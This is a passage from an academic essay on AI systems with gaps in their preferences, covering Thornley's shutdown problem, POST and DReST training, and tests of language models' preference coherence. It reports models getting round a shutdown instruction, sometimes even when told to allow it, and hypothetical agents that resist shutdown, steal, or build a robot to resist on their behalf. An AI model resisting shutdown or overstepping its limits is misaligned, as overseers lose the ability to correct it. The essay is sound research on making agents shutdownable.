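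They suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates each option separately for freedom and for security. Next, the person weighs these evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides. A reward model learns from the decision and has no separate record of the earlier stages.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for building systems whose rankings have gaps. The first is that such systems can be faithful to people whose own rankings have gaps. The second is safety, because many utility functions give a capable system reasons to seek power. For example, if an assistant is rewarded for doing whatever users ask and adds up rewards across all its conversations, it has a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that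 an assistant should rank one outcome against another only when users make the same kinds of requests in the same order in both.

This has the same structure as Bader's ranking, which compares outcomes only when they have equally many people, and it has a similar drawback. A user might be far better off asking about a worrying symptom than about a film, but the assistant would not rank the first conversation higher. That drawback may be acceptable if it keeps the assistant from manipulating people.

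The objection to complete rankings doesn't extend to rewards for narrow tasks. People buying groceries usually know how to weigh quality against cost, so a complete ranking does little harm. Raters often judge something narrow too, such as how well an answer follows instructions. Problems arise when designers treat the raters' scores as a measure of how good outcomes are overall.

For systems with broader uses, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards for the system's social role. They argue that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A general assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant. This leaves room for relationships, since roles are partly about what people owe one another. But standards such as honesty and helpfulness can conflict. If designers enforce them by asking judges to pick the better of two answers, they are again relying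 on forced choices.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that preference data mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. A user may want meaningful connection, but a recommender system measures engagement, its owner counts daily users, and investors look at revenue. Describing values in plain text, as in a language model's constitution, doesn't solve the problem either, because the text may contain slogans as easily as values and lacks the structure to support reliable reasoning.

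The proposed "thick models of value" would represent what a value is, what justifies it and how it relates to other values and shared norms. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. The proposal restricts what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should hold.

That restriction is a substantial ethical claim, and people who disagree about values will probably also disagree about which of their desires are merely impulses. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It has a clearer advantage for relational theories, because a model that represents shared norms and commitments could take account of Mira and Tom's friendship, which separate satisfaction scores can't do. But knowing why someone values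 both freedom and security doesn't by itself show how to trade one for the other.

### What a system does at a gap

The main objection to all these proposals is that a system has to act. Even if neither A nor B is better, it will do one of them or do nothing, which is also a choice. So perhaps its designer might as well rank A and B from the start.

But a system with a gap in its ranking can behave differently from any system with a complete ranking. Suppose that, like the agent trading pizzas, it switches only for an improvement. It will keep A if offered B, and keep B if offered A or A⁺. No complete and transitive ranking of the three can explain this. Keeping B when A⁺ is available means that B is at least as good as A⁺ and therefore better than A, so the system should have switched from A to B. A ranking could explain the behaviour only if it counted the system's starting point as part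 of the outcome.

The difference matters more when a system has many users. Suppose an AI careers adviser serves a million people for whom the artist's life and the banker's are incomparable. If its reward model scores banking higher by 0.01, an adviser that maximises this score will recommend banking to all of them. If the reward model leaves the two lives unranked, the adviser can describe both and let each person choose. Each person then makes a decision that their values left open, rather than reporting a ranking they already had, and different people can decide differently.

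A system will ask less if each question lowers its payoff. In the assistance game with a person who never makes mistakes, deferring was worth 2 and acting was worth 0.5, so asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 1.5. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending messages.

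Eckersley considers other responses to a gap, such as waiting, choosing at random and searching for a better option. When there is time, searching is the most attractive of these, because a third career might offer more fulfilment than the artist's life and more comfort than the banker's. Waiting can make things worse if options disappear, as they did for Sartre's student. Choosing at random treats the options evenly, but few people would want a coin toss to decide whether they live in a democracy.

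A bad rule for choosing between outcomes that a ranking leaves uncompared can be worse than a questionable ranking. With a critical range, adding people can keep a harmful outcome from ranking as worse, so a system that may do anything that isn't worse may harm some people if it also creates others. A system that acts only when it can make things better avoids this, but under Bader's ranking it would not carry out any rescue that also created one extra person. Designers therefore have to test the ranking and the rule together.

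Designers also have to decide where each gap in the ranking begins and ends. If they accept any exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 units of comfort for a unit of fulfilment, they have to choose those two limits, which may be as hard to justify as a single rate. A range is still easier to defend when people disagree, because it can include everyone's rate.

A driverless taxi with half a second to choose between two kinds of risk has no time to ask anyone, so it needs a rule in advance, and its passengers will experience that rule as a ranking. If its designers record the case as a gap in the value theory's ranking and write the rule separately, regulators and passengers can see that the rule is a policy choice and ask for a different one. But if the rule exists only as a small difference between two learned scores, they may never find out that there was a choice.

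## Artificial agents with incomplete preferences, designed and measured

A designer might want an AI system to have gaps in its ranking of outcomes for reasons unrelated to which outcomes are better. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they keep running, so that they will let people turn them off. Other researchers have tried to measure language models' existing rankings, which raises the question of how to recognise a gap in a system's ranking from its choices.

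### Why an agent might protect its off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can influence whether people press its shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Let U be the agent's prospects if the button stays unpressed, and P its prospects if someone presses it. An agent that prefers U to P will try to prevent a press, because that raises the chance of U from 50 to 90 per cent. Likewise, an agent that prefers P to U will try to cause one.

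Thornley proves this from six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive, and its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. It prefers a higher chance of a better prize, and it doesn't mind if probability shifts between prizes it is indifferent between. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It judges tampering with the button only by the prospects that result.

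Thornley's second theorem introduces completeness, which isn't among the six. The theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer U to P or P to U. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and carrying on until it has earned $10, and prefers earning more to earning less. By transitivity, it prefers carrying on if it can earn $11 and prefers shutting down if it can earn only $9. So if its ranking is complete, almost any change in its prospects gives it a reason to interfere with the button. A preferential gap, unlike indifference, can remain when one of the options improves. By Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

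Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about emergencies from the first theorem, because it doesn't involve anyone asking the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about what people want would rather not defy it. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to. This is a fair point about agents that care somewhat about people's wishes, but Thornley is concerned with agents whose training has failed to make them care enough.

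The evidence from existing models is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still got round it in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions seem to have caused at least some of the resistance.

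### No preference about how long to run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a complete course of events for the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

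Let (1) and (2) be trajectories of the same length in which the agent earns $1 and $2 respectively before shutdown, and let (1, 2) be a longer one in which it earns $1 and then $2. A POST agent that makes money for its user prefers (2) to (1), but has no preference between (1, 2) and either of them. It can't be indifferent in both cases, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between (2) and (1). Broome's argument about neutrality had the same form, with extra people in place of extra time. Thornley notes that POST resembles same-number utilitarianism, which leaves outcomes with different numbers of people unranked.

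POST resembles same-number utilitarianism only in form. Same-number utilitarianism is a claim about which outcomes are better, and the gaps in its ranking are hard to believe. A designer who builds a POST agent can think that a longer run is usually better and still want an agent that doesn't act on that view.

It would be alarming if the agent chose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world won't face a choice between definite lengths. Whatever it does, it will assign some probability to shutdown at each time. If it ever assigned a length zero probability and then updated on its evidence in the usual way, no evidence could raise that probability above zero. All its options are therefore lotteries over the same lengths, and POST doesn't require it to choose between those at random.

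If an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between any of the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley uses the same principle to predict what the agent will do. An agent with no preference between different lengths won't give anything up to make some lengths more likely than others, a condition Thornley calls Neutrality.

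In one of Thornley's examples, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown uses up enough resources to make one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average will resist. A neutral agent compares the options at each length separately, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at each one, and allows it. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always requires giving something up, so the example is typical. In exceptional cases, the agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site, or take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to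 make many more paperclips.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose spending the user's money brings in $1 whenever shutdown comes, while investing it brings in nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. With some further conditions, including the axioms of expected utility theory for lotteries within each length, Thornley shows that the agent will choose the option X with the largest sum

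Σ u(X | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. If a dollar counts equally at each length, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and spending scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula.

This formula ranks every pair of lotteries over the same finite set of lengths. If Thornley is right that a competent agent will face only such choices, the agent's preferences once trained will be complete over all the options it actually has, even though gaps helped shape those preferences during training.

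These preferences do give the agent unusual attitudes to risk. Thornley assumes Negative Dominance to extend the agent's preferences from trajectories to lotteries, and the resulting agents violate Independence, which is one of the two options in Lederman's dilemma about the collector of marbles and matchsticks. The violation has a practical consequence. Suppose the agent has made $2 and is waiting for news. If the news is bad, it will run for another step and make nothing. If the news is good, people will probably shut it down before that step, but it will make $3 if they don't. The agent could now build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good.

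With the robot, a larger share of the longer runs are profitable, which raises the average total in those runs from $2.50 to $3.33. The total in the shorter runs is $2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot, although the agent itself wouldn't pay to resist shutdown once the news had arrived. Thornley replies that people will probably notice such commitments, because they use resources and neutral agents won't spend extra resources to hide them. That is plausible when the commitment is a robot, but less so when it is only a few lines of code.

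### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward meant to produce POST agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row and cannot remember earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

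r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m stops longer runs from earning more reward just because they offer more coins. The other factor penalises repetition. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in all four earlier rounds, its reward in the fifth round is multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.23 if it chooses the short one. An agent with a memory could alternate, but an agent without one can vary its choices only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

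They scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. With two lengths available, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

The first experiments trained simple agents on one grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 based on new designs. Under two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and about 0.74 for usefulness with both. An agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.74 for neutrality, so a score of 0.75 can reflect quite uneven choices. Surprisingly, the DReST agents were 11 and 18 per cent more useful on new grids than agents rewarded only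 for coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

An updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, adds experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. Another 500 prompts tested Neutrality, which the models had not been trained on, by letting a model make a longer trajectory more likely if it accepted a lower score at every length.

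| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

After training, both models almost never chose the bad trajectories, so they hadn't just learned to answer at random. A neutral agent would never give something up to get a longer run, but these models still did so about a quarter of the time.

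In further tests, the models could influence shutdown either with no effect on their score or with a better score at every length. Qwen became close to indifferent in the first case and favoured influence in the second, as the theory predicts. Llama tended to avoid influence in both cases. Part of its apparent neutrality is therefore probably a tendency to avoid influencing shutdown, which might be welcome in practice but isn't what Thornley's argument describes.

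### What neutrality costs

An agent that acts as if it can't affect when it is shut down will sometimes be reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing gives it a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown, compared with 1 per cent for honest work. If it stays on, it will make another $100. Stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. On average, it makes $3 for its user when it could have made $100.

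Thornley's main reply is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. An agent that resisted shutdown wouldn't give them that chance. This is an advantage, but only if somebody notices the theft and the damage can be repaired.

Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. Thorstad adds that the loss can be as large as we like, because we can place any number of coins where the agent reaches them only in the longer run. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that he would be better off with the money in both cases, so he shouldn't pay. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral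 agent ignores that pressing the button would give it more time.

That is true of the number of coins but not of the proportion. In one of the grids used by Cullen and colleagues, the best short run collects 2 coins and the best long run collects 4. An agent that always takes the long run gets 4, and one that takes each run half the time averages 3, a loss of 25 per cent. If the long run offered 100, the first agent would get 100 and the second would average 51. With two lengths, an evenly random agent never loses more than half, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

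Thornley had already answered part of the objection in discussing a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner prefers paying and keeping the windshield intact to not paying and finding it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Thorstad also objects to the agent's performance, and its users may well want it to keep running.

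A better reply is that Thornley doesn't expect agents to choose lengths at random outside training. The coin-collecting example therefore overstates the loss in ordinary work, where a neutral agent can still invest and plan. The stealing example is a better guide, and the loss there is 97 per cent. How often real tasks resemble that example is an empirical question, and Thorstad relies on worked examples rather than measurements. We can't answer it from the high usefulness scores either, because they compare an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the updated account proposes a way to measure performance that avoids it.

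Neutrality would be much harder to accept as a view about populations. A planner who followed it would ask how people would fare given each possible population size and ignore how likely each size is. Such a planner would sacrifice nothing to prevent human extinction, and would accept near-certain extinction in return for a small gain to whoever exists. An artificial agent that satisfies Neutrality, by contrast, is meant to ignore something that may have great value.

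### Rankings from forced choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models already have fairly coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models chose more decisively, which the researchers took as a sign that completeness emerges as models improve.

Decisive answers are weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete, because the models, like raters who must pick a winner, couldn't answer that neither outcome was better. Such answers do count against gaps in its preferences where a model chooses at random, but a model could also fill a gap by choosing the same way every time, for instance by picking the more familiar phrase.

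In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such choices respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. The instructions suggested changing the quality of a generator, for example, but not the number of generators. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each seven-step ladder of outcomes was in a clear order, and 100 of 146 passed.

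Ajayi and colleagues paired each step on a ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options in half the trials. That makes 420,000 choices per model. For each ladder and statement, they recorded how often the model chose each of the seven steps. The resulting sequence of seven rates passes if the rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a sequence of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent fails because the rate drops from 50 to 48. The monotonicity score is the share of the 3,000 sequences that pass.

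| OpenAI model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini was more coherent than the larger Standard model, both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't always increase with size in this family. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three models, but it didn't help every model tested. With reasoning, GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent, the highest score in the study.

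The models could rank steps within a ladder. Even without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard chose the higher step 99 per cent of the time when both options came from the same ladder. Across the models, knowing the step helped to predict new choices for about 95 per cent of ladders, so GPT-5.4 Standard's failures were not due to ignoring the ladders altogether. The failures occurred when models compared an improved outcome with something of a different kind, which is also where we would look for gaps based on the small-improvement argument.

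### Rankings that don't work as incentives

A model's choices between outcomes might also have little to do with what it does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities to seven models' choices. The outcomes were saving the lives of people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

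Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of each prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three other models judged pairs of the resulting texts without knowing which outcome each text had been written for.

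Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of the cases they could decide, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were capable of better work. Urging them to make an effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

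When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models didn't always ignore the promised funding, though it may show only that training had made them wary of harmful requests. A conscientious translator might also do equally good work for any cause, so the result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences. It does show that a well-fitting utility function isn't enough to establish that a model pursues what it ranks highly.

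### A gap or a contradiction

Ajayi and colleagues treat a drop in the scores as a sign of incoherence. A model that prefers A to B, A⁺ to A, and B to A⁺ has cyclic preferences. Their interpretation is right if every forced choice expresses a preference. But a model with a preferential gap between A and B must choose one without preferring it, and it can then choose B over A⁺ without contradicting itself.

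Their test is therefore a poor guide to gaps. A model that responds to a gap by choosing differently at different steps will fail, but one that makes the same choice at every step will pass, because the test penalises only drops. A level sequence may also mean that the other statement is so much better or worse that the changes make no difference. The rates for Opus 4.6 were notably level, which may partly explain its high score.

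Small differences in wording are a more likely explanation for the drops than chance, though chance could explain some of them. If a model chose at random at two neighbouring steps, with 20 trials at each, the higher step would win less often about 44 per cent of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, and the models usually chose one option almost always or almost never. Wording could have tipped the choice because the model had a gap in its preferences, or because it had no stable view.

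The models did worst on subjects where people disagree. With reasoning, the average score was 89 per cent for life and species, but 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. We would expect this if gaps arise from conflicting values, but the averages come from four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, which is far too few to show much.

A better test would word each option in several equivalent ways and check which choices stay the same. It would also check whether the model will give something up to make one outcome more likely, for example by accepting a slightly worse version of both outcomes.

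| | A or B | A⁺ or B | Pays to make A more likely than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | A | A⁺ | yes, if the cost is small |
| Indifferent | varies | A⁺ | no |
| Gap | varies | varies | no |
| Circular preferences | A | B | yes, if the cost is small |

In the last row, the model also chooses A⁺ over A. Large improvements provide a further check, because most gaps close once one option is improved enough. A gap is a good explanation if the model's choices vary over a middle stretch of the ladder and are firm and sensible at both ends, but not if firm choices keep reversing all the way up. A model that is unsure which outcome is better might resemble one with a gap, but it should be willing to give something up for information that would settle the matter.

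The language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* come close to showing the pattern expected of a gap in preferences. Before training, Qwen chose the long trajectory 99.5 per cent of the time. Afterwards it chose the best long and best short trajectories equally often, and still rejected the worse trajectory of each length. It also gave something up to get a longer run about half as often as before. The experimenters knew which gap to look for because they had trained the model to have it.

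These were still choices between options on a list, and such choices failed to predict how hard models worked in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. To find out whether a neutral agent will let people turn it off, researchers would have to watch it partway through a long task, when it could keep itself running by letting its work suffer slightly and no prompt had mentioned that option.
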